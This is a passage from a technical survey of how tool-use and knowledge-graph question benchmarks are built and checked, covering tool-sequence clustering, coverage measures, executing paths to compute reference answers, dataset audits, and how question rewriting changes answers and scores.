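A weighted edit distance measures how similar two sequences of tool calls are. It is the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence into the other. Adding or removing a call has a weight of 1. Replacing a call has a weight of 0.33 if both tools do the same kind of thing, such as two flight searches, and 0.66 if both read data or both change data but do different things. Replacing a reading tool with a writing tool has a weight of 1.

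For example, one sequence looks up a customer, searches direct flights and books a trip. A second looks up the customer, searches one-stop flights and changes a booking, so its distance from the first is 0.33 + 0.66 = 0.99. A third looks up the customer, cancels a booking and sends a certificate, so its distance from the first is 1 + 0.66 = 1.66. The ordinary edit distance is 2 in both cases, even though the second sequence is more similar to the first.

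The program classes two tools as the same kind if their names start with the same word. This works for "search direct flight" and "search one-stop flight", but it would fail for LegalAgentBench, where the names of all 28 database tools start with "get". Replacing a court lookup with a company lookup would count as a change of only 0.33. A designer who reuses the measure has to group the tools by hand or rename them.

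K-medoids clustering then forms the groups. The program picks K sequences as initial centres and assigns every other sequence to the nearest one. Within each group, it then chooses the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others as the new centre, or medoid. It repeats both steps until the centres stop changing. A medoid is always a real sequence from the pool, so the method doesn't need to average lists of tool names, which can't be done sensibly.

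The judge checks each medoid again. If it rejects one, the program tries the next closest member of the group. If it rejects the whole group, the program draws a new pool to find a replacement, keeping the centres that have already passed. Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per domain.

Medoids favour typical sequences over outliers, which Keren and colleagues intend because they want a benchmark to reflect common patterns of tool use. So a rare but important procedure will get a task only if enough other sequences are similar to it.

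### How to measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of available tools that the tasks use. In *AgentAssay* (2026), if an agent has ten tools and the tests trigger three, tool coverage is 0.30. This measure ignores how the agent uses each tool and in what order, so *AgentAssay* measures path coverage separately. Tool coverage and path coverage can differ widely, as they did in UniToolBench.

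Keren and colleagues compare tool sequences in three other ways. The first is the average weighted edit distance between tasks. The second is the type-token ratio from linguistics, which here is the number of different runs of consecutive tools divided by the total number of runs. The third is the entropy of tool use, scaled so that 1 means the tasks use all tools equally. The table compares the corrected version of τ²-Bench with τᶜ-Bench. The telecom figures count only calls that change something.

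| Measure | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls per task | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |
| Different pairs of consecutive tools | 20 → 133 | 65 → 127 | 57 → 279 |
| Type-token ratio, pairs only | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.44 |
| Type-token ratio, average for runs of 2–6 | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Average edit distance between tasks | 3.8 → 8.4 | 4.9 → 7.1 | 4.3 → 5.5 |
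| Evenness of tool use | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.80 |

The clearest gain is in the number of different tool pairs. The airline's 14 tools allow 196 ordered pairs, of which the original tasks cover 10% and τᶜ-Bench covers 68%. The original 50 tasks also had only 30 different tool sequences, whereas every τᶜ-Bench sequence is unique.

The edit distances are harder to interpret because the new tasks are much longer, and longer sequences can differ in more places. Dividing the distance by the average length is a crude correction, but it reverses the result in all three domains, with the normalized distance falling from 1.3 to 0.7 for the airline, 1.0 to 0.7 for the shop and 0.95 to 0.85 for telecom.

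A separate comparison gave a similar result. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly and sampled 100 sequences of the same lengths from TASTE. TASTE had a slightly higher average edit distance (3.51 against 3.34), a higher type-token ratio (0.84 against 0.49) and more unique sequences (68 against 56), but GPT-6 Luna used the tools slightly more evenly. Nobody checked how many of these sequences were plausible.

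### Paths first or goals first

Keren and colleagues object to the usual practice of starting with a customer's story, because the tool combinations then depend on which situations the task's author thought of. The 20 pairs in the airline tasks support this objection.

Their own examples show the problem with starting from a sequence of calls and writing a request to fit it. One airline sequence has the agent list every airport, look up the customer's profile a second time and search for an unrelated flight. To justify these calls, the LLM that wrote the task invented a passenger who wants the airport list for future holidays, asks the agent to recheck his membership, and wonders about another trip. In a shop task, a customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because she accidentally closed it. Someone might make any one of these requests, but the LLM included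 them only to account for calls already in the sequence.

The scoring does not require the unusual calls either. Only three of the ten calls in the airline task change the database, and the score depends only on the database's final state, so an agent that never listed the airports could still pass. In practice, agents make most of these calls because the simulated customer asks for them. The shortest successful runs on the airline tasks average 10.6 calls, compared with 11.4 in the reference sequences, but the 10.6 figure uses the reference sequence's length for any task that no run solved.

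*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deliberately starts from goals to build 1,000 tasks for agents that operate 33 desktop applications, such as browsers and office programs. For each application, Wei and colleagues first write a checking program that can inspect its state, for example by reading a saved file or a browser's settings. They then have an LLM propose user goals without guiding it with the list of available checks, because they worry that a generator that knew the list would propose only what is easy to check.

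The program drops goals that are too simple or that need data it cannot create. It keeps a goal if an existing check covers it, and otherwise adds a new check if the application exposes the necessary information. Code still cannot fully verify some goals, and Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks for this reason. For example, whether an arrow in a diagram connects two particular boxes may be clear only from the picture.

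Starting from goals does not guarantee variety. To guard against what they call "coverage collapse", Wei and colleagues review each application's tasks by feature, look for repeated or missing kinds of work, and add new goals to fill the gaps. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks in business software, tags each task with the capabilities it needs but does not prescribe a path. Tags and feature lists are much coarser than counts of tool sequences. They can show that a benchmark includes refunds, but not that all its refund tasks follow the same four calls.

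The goals in *OpenComputer* come from an LLM, not from users, so the word "realistic" also needs care there. *RealClawBench* (2026) tests realism more directly by comparing existing agent benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions of the OpenClaw agent. It finds that the benchmarks have a different mix of tasks and too few requests that depend on the user's own files and the current state of the environment. The comparison covers a single group of users, mostly developers, so it doesn't show what a realistic airline or legal task looks like. Neither Keren and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report a comparison with real requests.

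### Conditions and loops

A fixed sequence of tools cannot express every task. For example, a user might ask an agent to find all of a company's subsidiaries, check each for lawsuits, and look up the court only for lawsuits over a million yuan. The number of calls depends on how many subsidiaries there are, and some calls happen only if earlier results meet a condition. *EnvFactory* lets a path split into branches, which helps with parallel lookups but not with loops or conditions.

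For this reason *Agent-World* uses a second method alongside its random walks. An LLM reads the descriptions of the tools and the database and writes a difficult question. It then writes a Python program that answers the question by calling the tools, with loops, conditions and totals where necessary. If the program crashes, the LLM repairs it. The output of the working program becomes the reference answer, and the LLM also writes a program to check other agents' answers.

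This method writes the question before the solution, so it loses the main advantage of starting from a path. A program can run without errors and still answer a slightly different question. Since the same model writes the question, the solution and the checking program, one misreading can affect all three. *Agent-World* keeps a task only if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts. That removes many impossible tasks, but not tasks where the agent misreads the question the same way the model did.

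## Checking entities and computing the answer

A path from the planning tree is a sequence of tools, and a program must supply a real company, court or case as its starting point. LegalAgentBench runs the path to find entities that complete it, and the same kind of run produces the reference answer.

### Running the path

In outline, the entity check that Li and colleagues use is a short loop:

```
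for each possible starting entity:
    run the calls in order, passing each result to the next call
    drop the entity if any call returns an error or nothing
keep two of the entities that remain
```

For the spending-restriction question, the program has the 10,125 rows of the company register to try. With the registration code 91320115773957541H, the three calls return the following:

1. The name lookup returns Jiangsu Yanning New Material Technology Development Co., Ltd.
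2. The search for spending restrictions finds four cases under that name. The call requests only the amount involved in each, so it returns 686,550, 385,353, 17,875 and 2,456,446 yuan.
3. The adding tool returns their sum:

686,550 + 385,353 + 17,875 + 2,456,446 = 3,546,224 yuan

The program stores this sum as the reference answer, so no person or LLM has to work it out. This matters more as paths get longer, because there are more chances to make a mistake.

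Four of the 46 rows in the restriction table belong to this company, so the path can work for at most 43 companies, or about 0.4% of the register.

The program has to check the output of every call, not just the last one. If a company has no restrictions, the search returns nothing, and many sum functions return 0 for an empty list. A program that checked only the final output would store that 0 as an ordinary total. A record with a blank amount could go undetected in a similar way.

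### What a successful run shows

A successful run shows that an agent with the same tools can reach the answer by this route, and that the answer agrees with the database. TaskBench and UniToolBench never run their reference calls, so they can't show either of these things. But the question is about a real company, and a successful run still leaves several doubts about whether 3,546,224 yuan is the right answer.

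The stored total may be too low. The search matches a company's name, but the register keeps former names in a separate field. If a court had opened a fifth case before the company changed its name, the search would miss it. The table may also lack some cases.

The total may be out of date, because a court can lift or impose restrictions after the designers copy the data. It may also be wrong, because a clerk could have entered one of the four amounts incorrectly and the program would add it without an error message.

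A program needs only one fact to name a film's director, but it needs all the relevant facts to answer a question about a total, a count or "which ones did not". Cattaneo and colleagues give two examples that their system generated from Wikidata. One is about how many songs by the country singer Neal McCoy came out on Atlantic Records, and the stored answer is 21. If Wikidata lacks a song, the count is wrong. The other is about which sled-dog drivers took part in the 1997 Yukon Quest race without winning it. If Wikidata lacked the record of the victory, the query would list the winner among the losers.

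A question may also have more than one correct answer. The LegalAgentBench example identifies the company by its registration code, which no other company shares. If a question gives only a name, the agent may find a different company or person with the same name as the one in the program's record. And if a path takes one item from a list, the program may store only one of several correct answers.

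### An audit of older question sets

Knowledge-graph question sets provide some evidence of how common these problems are. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 sets. (KG-RAG systems fetch facts from a knowledge graph and pass them to an LLM.) Two annotators reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged 57% of the pairs correct.

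The table gives an example of each main kind of fault. WebQSP is a 2016 revision of WebQuestions, and KQA Pro is a set of questions generated from small programs.

| Fault | Question | Stored answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? (WebQSP) | 2005 | A year is not a place |
| Outdated answer | Who is the president of Peru now? (WebQSP) | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
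| Incomplete answer | What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene? (GrailQA) | *Darwinius masillae* | Many other fossils qualify |
| Ambiguous question | What was the book written by Charles Darwin? (WebQSP) | 153 entries, 94 of them different | He wrote many books |
| Wrong entity | Is Bristol or Jerusalem lower above sea level? (KQA Pro) | Bristol | The identifier given for Jerusalem belongs to a musician |
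| No factual answer | What to do today in Atlanta with kids? (WebQSP) | | The answer is a matter of taste |

The annotators judged only 52% of the pairs correct in WebQSP and 49% in CWQ, a set of harder questions built from WebQSP. KG-RAG researchers use these two sets most. FreebaseQA, a collection of trivia questions, had the highest share of correct pairs, at 98.67%. But most of its questions need only one fact, and GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions without access to the graph.

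The figures for individual datasets are rough because Zhang and colleagues sampled only 60 pairs from most of them, though they sampled 300 from CWQ and 100 from WebQSP. GrailQA's score of 30%, for example, is consistent with a true rate from about 20% to 43%. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The 15 rows of the results table average 56%, and pooling all the sampled pairs gives about 54%. MetaQA scores 20% in the table and 25% in the text, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives FreebaseQA's 98.67%. These discrepancies are too small to change the main finding that a large share of the pairs are faulty.

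The audit also gives some evidence of how well computing answers by running queries prevents errors. The six datasets in the table that were built from generated queries or programs (CWQ, GraphQuestions, LC-QuAD, CFQ, GrailQA and KQA Pro) average 54%, compared with 57% for the other nine. The comparison is crude because the annotators also marked down unclear questions, which running a query cannot prevent. Many of the problems also come from the data. Freebase shut down in 2016, so an answer that matched it then can be wrong or incomplete now.

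### Checking a model's answer against a query

Zhang and colleagues built the generator KGQAGen to avoid these faults. LegalAgentBench starts from a path, whereas in KGQAGen an LLM writes the question, answer and query together, and a program then runs the query to check the answer.

1. The program takes an entity from a Wikipedia list of important topics and collects about 15 facts around it from Wikidata.
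2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts support a clear question with at least two hops. If not, it names entities to explore further, and the program adds 10–15 facts about each. Starting from the Nobel Prize, for instance, it should explore Alfred Nobel rather than Norway, which is too general.
3. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the set of answers, the facts that support them, and a SPARQL query.
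4. The program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results equal the model's answers, it keeps the question.
5. If they differ, GPT-4o-mini revises the query, and the program tries again, up to three times. If no version matches, the program discards the question.

This produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 passed the check. Zhang and colleagues named the resulting set KGQAGen-10k and judged 96% of a sample of 300 to be correct.

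Cattaneo and colleagues use a similar approach in SynthKGQA. The system samples 20–100 connected facts, and an LLM writes a question that needs a set number of them, along with the answer, the entities named in the question, and a query. SynthKGQA then runs the query on the full graph and discards the question if the results lack the LLM's answer or if the query does not use all the facts and named entities that the LLM listed. Only 10–25% of the candidates reach the final set. For their Wikidata set, GTSQA, Cattaneo and colleagues sampled facts from a 2015 extract, then ran the queries on a July 2025 copy to remove questions that relied on outdated facts.

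The two systems treat disagreement differently. Let M be the set of answers the model gives and Q the set the query returns.

- KGQAGen keeps the question if M = Q.
- SynthKGQA keeps it if the model's single answer is in Q, and stores all of Q as the correct answers.

One GTSQA question is about who directed an Italian film, originally in French, that adapts the novel *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. The model's sample of facts contained one such film, by Fernando Cerchio. When the program ran the query on current Wikidata, it found a second, by Henri Decoin. SynthKGQA stores both directors as correct. Under KGQAGen's rule, GPT-4o-mini would have to revise the query because the answers from the sample and the query differ.

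That revision is the weak point of KGQAGen's check. The model's answers stay fixed while the query changes, so a revised query could pass by adding a condition that excludes Decoin, which would leave the question with an executable query but an incomplete answer. Revising the answer would make more sense here, because the model saw only a few facts and the query searches the whole graph.

SynthKGQA's rule instead accepts queries that are too broad, because their results still include the model's answer. The program then stores the wrong extra answers along with it. Neither rule tests whether the query means the same as the question, since one model writes both and can misread the facts the same way each time. Zhang and colleagues also point out that errors and gaps in Wikidata carry over into the questions.

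Even so, running the query is a much stronger test than relying on the model's judgement. The generator behind Dynamic-KGQA, a 2025 dataset, has an LLM decide whether the facts support the answer and never runs a query. Zhang and colleagues judged 45% of the question-answer pairs sampled from it correct.

### Answers in the question and unnecessary clues

The query check tests only whether an answer is correct, so it can pass questions whose answers are too easy to find. Cattaneo and colleagues found that 9.4% of the test questions in KGQAGen-10k, about 100 out of 1,079, contain the answer word for word, and all of these had passed the check.

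They also found a leak in how Zhang and colleagues tested KG-RAG systems. These systems start searching the graph from an entity in the question. Zhang and colleagues started them at the entity from which KGQAGen had grown its sample of facts, and that entity is one of the answers in 70.8% of the test questions. The leak does not seem to have helped the systems much. The best of the four, which used GPT-4o, reached 60% accuracy, against 54% for GPT-4o alone.

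To avoid circular questions, Cattaneo and colleagues require the facts behind each question to form a tree, which means they connect without loops. Every end of the tree must be either an entity named in the question or the answer. They report that no GTSQA question contains its answer. For a benchmark like LegalAgentBench, a program could catch most circular questions with a simpler check, by searching each question for the text of its answer. This check would have flagged the question about courts near the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court.

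A question can also contain unnecessary clues. Cattaneo and colleagues call a question minimal if leaving out any of its named entities changes the answers. To test this, a program removes entities from the query, along with the facts that connect them to the answer, and runs the remaining query. Testing a question with s named entities takes up to 2ˢ − 1 queries, or 3 for two entities and 31 for five.

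For example, one question is about an instrument that both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists guitar, piano and voice for the child, but only guitar for Lickerish. The question seems to need three facts, but the clue about Lickerish is enough to answer it. Of the 30,477 training questions in GTSQA, 7,852 (26%) are not minimal in this sense. Cattaneo and colleagues label these and allow only minimal questions in the test set.

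The result depends on the data at the time of the test. If someone added the lute to Lickerish's entry, the clue about Geffen's child would become necessary.

The same idea applies to tool calls. The company in the LegalAgentBench example has four restriction cases, so the agent has to add their amounts. If the entity check had picked a company with a single case, the adding tool would have returned the number it received, and an agent could have skipped that call, but the task would still count as three hops. Li and colleagues' check cannot catch this because it tests only whether each call returns something. A stricter version would also require each step to change the result.

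Removing named entities does not reveal every shortcut, because the graph may hold a different, shorter route from the question to the answer. Cattaneo and colleagues compared the intended facts with those on the shortest routes between the named entities and the answer. They found that 90% of the intended facts lie on a shortest route for two-hop questions, but only 27.5% do for four-hop questions. So the longer questions usually have a connection to their answers that is shorter than the intended one. Most of these connections probably do not help answer the question, since two people may be linked only because they come from the same country. But an agent that explores outwards from the named entities may reach the answer early and guess it.

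### The bias towards well-documented entities

The entity check also skews the questions toward atypical entities, because it keeps only those with a record in every table on the path. The spending-restriction tasks, for example, can be about only 0.4% of the companies in the register. Li and colleagues give no rule for choosing two entities when more than two pass. Taking the first two would favour entities that come early in the table, and choosing at random would avoid this.

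The effect grows with the length of the path. If each call returns something for 60% of entities and the calls are independent, 60% of entities pass a one-hop check, 22% a three-hop check and 8% a five-hop check. The drop is probably less steep in real data, because an entity with one kind of record is more likely to have others. A large company, for example, is likely to have lawsuits, subsidiaries and a law firm. Still, five-hop tasks will tend to be about better-documented entities than one-hop tasks. An LLM is more likely to have read about such entities in training, which could make long tasks easier than their length suggests.

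The check also removes every question whose right answer is that there is no record. When a lawyer looks into an ordinary company, most searches for penalties and restrictions return nothing, and "no restrictions on record" is a useful reply. An agent that invents a case whenever a search returns nothing would lose no points, as long as it made the right calls. Designers could keep a few entities for which a call correctly returns nothing. The question would have to refer to the records in the database, since an empty search does not prove that the company has no restrictions.

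Datasets built from knowledge graphs have their own biases. Zhang and colleagues start from 16,000 topics that Wikipedia editors consider important, yet 42% of the resulting questions are about the arts and 17% about astronomy. Cattaneo and colleagues sample from a 2.5-million-entity extract that they chose because its relations suit natural questions.

Questions with a single answer make up 84.5% of KGQAGen-10k and 86% of the GTSQA test set. KGQAGen's equality rule probably contributes to the high share in KGQAGen-10k. A model that sees a few dozen facts will rarely list all the answers to a broad question, so its answers will usually not match the query's.

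### Writing the starting state

Designers who control the database can have a program create the records a task needs instead of searching for an entity that already has them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for its telecom tasks, in which a customer has trouble with a mobile phone. The agent works in the company's system, and the simulated customer has tools for operating a mock phone. The database has only four customers and nine phone lines because the variety among tasks comes from the faults.

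Each fault has three kinds of function:

- **Initialization functions** create the problem, for example by turning on airplane mode.
- **Solution functions** are the tool calls that fix it, such as switching airplane mode off. Either the agent or the customer must be able to make them.
- **Assertion functions** test the final state, for example whether the phone has service.

Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that can't occur together in the same group. To build a task, a program picks at most one fault from each group and joins their functions together. This gave 2,285 tasks, from which they sampled 114 for the benchmark, with two to nine faults each, balanced across three kinds of complaint.

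For every task, a program creates the faults, applies all the solution functions, and confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the task remains unsolved until it has applied them all. Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data because airplane mode is on and the company has not enabled roaming for the line. Switching off airplane mode should leave the phone without data, and enabling roaming as well should restore it. If data came back after the first fix, the task would have only one real fault.

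How much this test proves depends on how the program runs it. If the program applies the fixes in order and checks the phone after each one, the test shows only that the last fix is necessary. Suppose fix A does nothing useful and fix B solves the whole problem. The phone still fails after A and works after B, so the task passes even though A is unnecessary. Leaving out each fix in turn would reveal this, but it requires one extra run per fix. Neither method would find a shorter solution that uses calls outside the stored one.

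Barres and colleagues describe their tasks as provably correct, meaning that the functions in the stored solution take the starting state to one that satisfies the assertions. Whether the assertions capture what the customer wants depends on the people who designed them, and a mistake in one assertion would affect every task that includes that fault.

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for command-line agents but deliberately starts from messy records. Its program fills a template with details such as a city, a recipient and a date, and creates the starting state. It runs the intended workflow on that state to get the reference commands, and generates the checks from the same template.

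In one task, the next step for a software release in Seattle is out of date. The agent has to retire the old entry, create a correct one and add a meeting to the calendar. It fails if it adds the new entry but leaves the old one in place. In another task, someone has already done half the work, and the agent must finish it without duplicating anything. The checks therefore cover what should stay the same as well as what should change.

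An entity check that keeps only clean, complete records would never produce tasks that start with a wrong entry or half-finished work. When Lai and colleagues tested seven models in spring 2026, none completed more than 17.4% of the tasks that involve replacing a wrong entry. On the half-finished tasks, scores ranged from 17% for Kimi K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because some models looked at the existing records before acting and others didn't. The benchmark's 362 tasks come from only 17 templates, about 21 each, so a single faulty template could distort the results for a whole type of task.

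## Rewriting the question

Once a path has its entities, a program can write the question by naming the steps in reverse. For the spending-restriction task, it would produce something like "What is the sum of the amounts of the spending-restriction cases of the company with registration code 91320115773957541H?"

Li and colleagues criticize such questions because nobody asks for information this way and because the wording reveals the solution path. An agent can plan by reading the question from right to left, and then only has to match each noun to a tool.

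In the shorter published task, the user asks for the "total amount of restricted high consumption" for the same code. The question no longer mentions a company or any cases, so the agent has to work out those steps itself, which it would not have to do if only the tone had been made friendlier.

### The five rules

Li and colleagues have GPT-4 rewrite each question under five rules:

1. Keep the core of the question and the user's intent.
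2. Add potentially misleading context that obscures the purpose of the question.
3. Keep the question coherent, fluent and close to everyday use.
4. Connect it to a legal need where possible.
5. Keep the critical points, so that the original and the new version have the same answer.

The second rule conflicts with the first and the fifth, because context that hides what the user wants can also change what they seem to want. The question about courts near the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court is a mild case. The user first says they would like detailed information about Beijing's court system, then asks which courts are in the same area as that court. The opening suggests a broader request, but the exact condition is still in the question.

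Even this context has a side effect. An agent that took the first sentence literally and listed every court in Beijing would get full credit under LegalAgentBench's keyword scoring, because its list would include both courts in the reference answer.

The rewritten questions hide the length of the path fairly well. Five-hop questions are only 25% longer on average than one-hop questions. Added context probably explains part of this, but many one-hop questions also ask for several pieces of information at once.

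GPT-4 cannot test whether it has followed the fifth rule. The published prompt does not mention the solution path, the tables or the answer, so the model has to judge from the wording alone whether both versions have the same answer. Li and colleagues leave the actual check to human reviewers.

### How a fluent rewrite changes the answer

Suppose a program produces this question about an invented company: "What is the sum of the amounts of the spending-restriction cases filed in 2021 of the parent company of Lantern Foods?" The database contains these cases:

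| Company | Type of case | Year filed | Amount (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Spending restriction | 2020 | 200,000 |
| Parent | Spending restriction | 2021 | 300,000 |
| Parent | Spending restriction | 2021 | 500,000 |
| Parent | Spending restriction | 2022 | 100,000 |
| Parent | Lawsuit | 2021 | 450,000 |
| Lantern Foods | Spending restriction | 2021 | 40,000 |

The program stores 300,000 + 500,000 = 800,000 yuan as the reference answer. Here are four possible rewrites:

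| Rewritten question | What changed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| We may lend to Lantern Foods. How much is at stake in the spending-restriction cases filed in 2021 against the company that owns it? | Only the wording | 800,000 |
| We may lend to Lantern Foods. How much is at stake in the spending-restriction cases against the company that owns it? | The year is gone | 1,100,000 |
| We may lend to Lantern Foods. How much is at stake in the court cases filed in 2021 against the company that owns it? | "Court cases" includes the lawsuit | 1,250,000 |
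| We may lend to Lantern Foods, which has a parent company. How much is at stake in the spending-restriction cases filed against the company in 2021? | "The company" could be either one | 800,000 or 40,000 |

All four sound natural, but an agent that correctly answers the second or third version gets no credit because the benchmark still expects 800,000. In the last version, the remark about the loan makes matters worse by drawing attention to Lantern Foods, so 40,000 is probably the more natural reading.

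Some changes leave the answer intact. If all the parent's restriction cases dated from 2021, the answer would still be 800,000 without the year in the question. The task would remain fair, but it would no longer test whether the agent checks dates.

### Writing the request from the tools

Shen and colleagues do without the mechanical question in TaskBench. GPT-4 writes the user's request directly from a sampled piece of the tool graph, a method they call back-instruct. They describe it in two steps:

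BackInstruct₁(Gₛ) → I

BackInstruct₂(Gₛ, I) → {P, Ḡ}

Gₛ is the sample of tools and links, I is the user's request, P is the list of steps in words, and Ḡ is the set of tool calls with their inputs. The model first invents a user who would need these tools, then fills in the inputs, which the sample lacks. In practice, a single prompt produces the request, the steps and the tool calls. The prompt requires the request to be practical, contain all the necessary information, and break down into exactly one step per tool.

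In one published example, the program sampled five tools for working with images and sound. GPT-4 wrote a request from an invented musician who wants to turn a sound file into a picture, merge it with another image, recolour the result to match a reference image, and extract any text from it. The request describes the steps in order, so it reveals the path much as a mechanical question does.

The reference calls for this example also differ from the sample, omitting the style-transfer tool and connecting the other four tools in a different order. Shen and colleagues automatically check for this kind of mismatch, so it is surprising to find one in an example meant to show the method's strengths.

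Back-instruct still works much better than letting the model choose the tools. The three experts who rated TaskBench's samples also rated requests for which GPT-4 had picked the tools itself. These scored 2.18 out of 5 for naturalness and 2.01 for complexity, little more than half of back-instruct's scores. The two methods' requests matched their tool calls about equally well.

Back-instruct differs from rewriting a template mainly in that the LLM has no earlier question to work from, so a reviewer can judge only whether the request makes sense and fits the tools. In LegalAgentBench, the path and entities determine the answer before the LLM rewrites the question, and a reviewer can compare the new wording with the old.

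The model is free to invent a purpose that connects the calls, and it sometimes invents a bad one. In the audit of TaskBench, five of the 17 faults that Shen and colleagues classified were in the request itself. One user asks for a summary of a long text but never supplies the text. Another asks the agent to find a training video's web address in a short comment praising the video, but the comment contains no address. The same approach produced the airline passenger in τᶜ-Bench who needs a list of every airport for future holidays.

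*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. It uses 250 tools on 28 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. OpenAI's o4-mini identifies which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to other tools and writes detailed tasks around the resulting chains. Tasks that score below 9 out of 10 for solvability or below 5 for usefulness are discarded. The LLM then rewrites each remaining task as a "fuzzy" version in conversational language that omits tool names and steps but keeps every number and other concrete value. The benchmark has 104 such tasks.

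One published example is from a traveller who wants a week-long camping trip that starts and ends in Denver. The traveller mentions no tools but wants the three closest parks by driving time, a warning for any day with more than a 50% chance of rain, and hotels within about 20 km. The request sounds conversational but is more precise than most people would be. This traveller and a cancer researcher in another published example both end by demanding hard evidence for friends or colleagues who won't accept anything vague, which suggests that the tasks share a formula.

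The solvability filter grades the detailed version of each task, before the rewrite. The LLM judge that scores the agents reads both versions, but the agents see only the fuzzy rewrite. If the rewrite drops a requirement, the judge can mark an agent down for not meeting a requirement it never saw. Wang and colleagues had people inspect the tasks but don't report how often the requirements differed between the two versions.

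### Testing whether the meaning survives

Cattaneo and colleagues test their rewrites automatically. In SynthKGQA, a different LLM from the one that wrote the question rewords it. For each question in the test set, GPT-4o-mini then receives the new wording together with the facts needed to answer it, and must give the right answer in two out of two attempts. If it fails, it tries again with the original wording. The results for the 1,630 candidates were:

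| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the new wording | 1,575 | 96.63% |
| Went back to the original wording | 47 | 2.88% |
| Dropped, because both versions failed | 8 | 0.49% |

Six of the eight dropped questions had ambiguous wording. The other two failed because of misspellings or because the answer did not match the stored text exactly.

The test catches rewrites that no longer make sense or that ask for something else. For example, if a rewrite changed a question about where someone is buried into one about where they were born, the supplied facts would not contain the answer. But the test cannot catch a rewrite that is too broad, because the model is given only the right facts, about three per question on average, and no wrong candidates.

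All three bad rewrites of the Lantern Foods question would probably pass. A model given only the parent's two restriction cases from 2021 would add them up to 800,000 whether or not the question included the year. It would do the same if the question said "court cases", and it would have no reason to think that "the company" meant Lantern Foods.

Cattaneo and colleagues publish some of their original and reworded questions side by side. One of the better rewrites turns "the mother of the spouse of Ruprecht V of Nassau" into his "mother-in-law". This is how people talk, and it hides a step, because the agent has to work out that it needs two relations. Another rewrite wrongly changes a baseball film that Clarence Brown produced for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer into one that he directed. The answer is still correct only because Brown did both on *Angels in the Outfield* (1951). If the producer had not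 also directed the film, the new question could have had a different answer or none.

A stronger test would have another model write a query from the reworded question alone, run it on the whole graph, and compare the results with those of the original query. This would catch the missing year and the broader "court cases". It would also reject some good questions because the model wrote a bad query.

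Cattaneo and colleagues also had annotators compare 150 of the test questions with their queries, two annotators to a question. For 12 questions (8%), one of the two either thought the question did not match the query or could not tell, although every question had passed the automatic test. The two never agreed that a question was mismatched, which suggests that most of these cases were borderline. The 8% is not an estimate of the rate for the whole dataset because the sample overrepresented the rarer question types.

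Questions with long paths are harder to phrase naturally, even though hiding the path matters most in them. For questions that follow a single chain from one named entity, annotators found no problem with fluency in 96% of their ratings at one hop and 92% at two, but only 65% at three and 71% at four. Each figure comes from only 7 to 13 questions. Cattaneo and colleagues also limit questions to six facts, because longer ones tend to become convoluted.

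### What vague wording does to scores

MCP-Bench's main results cover only the fuzzy versions of its tasks, so they don't show how much the fuzzy wording adds to the difficulty. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AM-Bench* by running the same tasks with complete and incomplete instructions. Their 48 tasks come from two existing benchmarks and include setting access permissions for a directory and transcribing audio.

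Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of one file task, the user asks for an exact line count. When the goal is ambiguous, the user asks for a suitable summary, and when it is missing, the user names the file but doesn't say what to do with it.

Huang and colleagues tested five models, each in four harnesses, which are the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. They always scored the agent against the complete version of the task, checking separately whether it finished the work and whether it kept to the constraints. The table averages the results for the ambiguous and missing versions.

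| What was unclear | Change from the complete version |
|---|---|
| Goal | 57.2 points fewer runs finished the task |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 66,600 more tokens per run, with no gain in success |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 2.1 points fewer finished, and 73.0 points fewer kept to the constraints |

Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three areas.

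These drops reflect both the agents' weaknesses and the information withheld from them. An agent can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't been told, and an agent that stopped to ask a sensible question left the task unfinished because nobody answered. The figures are best read as the effect of a rewrite that loses information, not as a measure of how badly agents handle casual language.

The result for constraints matters most for question rewriting. When a constraint is missing, the agent usually finishes the work and nothing looks wrong, whereas many runs with an unclear goal fail visibly. In the Lantern Foods example, an agent would confidently report 1,100,000 yuan. A designer who looked only at the scores would blame the agent for the wrong answer.

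Huang and colleagues also found that a model or harness that led on the complete tasks did not always keep its lead on the vaguely worded, incomplete ones. A rewriting model that strips information from some questions and not others can therefore change the ranking as well as lower the scores.

### What real users leave out

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, looked at what real users omit. For two weeks, they logged the conversations of three junior researchers with a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They then compared the researchers' first queries with the final versions. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked:

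- 45% of the first queries lacked a limit on the scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37% lacked a precise technical term.
- 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison.

About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The small sample covers three people who used one agent and includes only conversations in which the person rephrased the query, so it omits queries that worked the first time.

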